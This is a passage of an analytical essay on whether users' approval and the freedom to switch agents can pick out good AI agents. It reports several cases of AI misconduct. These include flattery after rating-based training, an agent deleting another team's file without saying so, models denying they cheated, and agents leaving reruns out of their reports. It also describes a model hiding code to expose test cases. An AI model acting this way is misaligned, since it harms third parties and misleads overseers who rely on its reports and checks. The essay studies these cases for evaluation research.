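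The same critics accept that training on users' ratings has misled people in real products. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it was too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had been holding flattery back. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good.

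Users in the trial saw only their own conversations. After the release, people posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans, and everyone could see how little its praise meant. If a model praises 95 percent of good plans and 90 percent of bad ones, its praise raises an even chance that a plan is good to only 51 percent. Users can work this out by comparing the praise they receive, but not from praise for a single plan. Public pressure then worked very quickly, though it might not have worked at all if the flattery had been too mild for people to find funny.

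Four months later, users put pressure on OpenAI in the other direction. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose that model each day.

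Many of the protesters said they were losing a companion, and others preferred the way GPT-4o wrote. They were good judges of both, much as Aristotle's guest is a good judge of the dinner. But their attachment to the model doesn't show whether it had given them sound advice about a marriage or a medicine. Users also disagree about what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes ChatGPT users who complain that it never challenges them, and others who credit its encouragement with improving their mental health.

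### Faults that users rarely see

An agent can also look satisfactory by cheating. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that cheating rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It gave the user the requested space by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it did not report this.

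The last column of the table gives a user's chance of catching an agent cheating at least once in 20 tasks, if she notices one cheat in 20 and the agent cheats as often as it did in Gray Swan's test.

| Agent | Runs in which it cheated | Chance that the user notices within 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 47% |

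She would have a fair chance of catching the worst agent, but she could hardly tell the first two apart, even though one cheats ten times as often as the other. Cheating rates in everyday use may differ a lot from those in the test, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios.

Asking an agent about its own conduct doesn't help much. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Waldron thought agents owe their principals an account of what they do, but when approval depends on that account, training can shape it too.

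Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found misleading accounts in longer pieces of work. The research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a training method for AI models, gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, and compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

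Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report. Both agents also described their new methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Little in the reports was directly untrue, and a manager who read only the reports would probably have been pleased with both agents. Epoch AI's researchers had to check the experiments to find these problems.

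### Work that a computer can check

For some tasks, the gap between how often good and bad work passes the user's checks stays large even when the agent is far more capable than the user. A shop owner who can't read code can still run tests on a program that calculates sales tax. If a correct program passes 99 percent of the time and a faulty one 5 percent, the gap is 0.94, and a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't change it.

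Mathematical proofs can be an even better signal. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step against fixed rules, so it rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the proof sounds. A user doesn't have to follow the proof, but she does have to make sure that it proves what she wanted, because a definition that leaves out an awkward case can make a correct theorem useless to her.

Checking work can be much easier than doing it, which is a serious problem for the view that only a doctor can judge a doctor. When checking is easier, better agents make the right of replacement more valuable, because the user can recognise better work immediately. Training an agent on the result of a check also rewards correct work directly, so the agent gains nothing from flattery.

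An agent may gain from attacking the check used to judge it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's evaluations of what models can do. An automatic check therefore needs protection from the agent, and somebody has to look at how the agent passed.

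A lot of work also has no such check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much research it is not. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If users can check only part of an agent's work, they may push it to neglect the rest, as with the teachers whose pay depends on test scores.

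### A trial of free switching

None of these studies let people switch agents freely over a long period and then measured how good their chosen agents were. Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, but only after short conversations and without scoring the advice. METR measured the work independently but did not offer a choice of agents.

A better trial would randomly assign each user one of six AI agents, under a neutral name so that reputation played no part. Half the users would keep that agent for three months, and the rest could switch at any time. The tasks would include some that users can check, such as small programs, and some that they can't, such as summaries of medical research. Specialists who didn't know which agent had done the work would grade a random sample and look for undisclosed shortcuts.

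If the users who could switch ended up with better agents than those who couldn't, their judgment would be good enough for selection to work. The researchers would need about 1,600 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in the agents' scores. Letting a third group see the specialists' grades before switching would show how much an intermediary adds.

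Personal advice would be harder to grade, because specialists may disagree about whether someone should leave a job. The researchers could ask users again six months later whether they regretted what they did. Users would still be relying on their own judgment, but they would have seen some of the consequences.

To find out whether approval narrows the gap, the researchers would also have to train the agents. They could make two copies of each agent, train one on users' ratings and the other on the specialists' grades, and repeat the trial with both sets after each round. If users became steadily worse at picking out the better agents among the copies trained on ratings, but not among the others, approval would be the likely cause.
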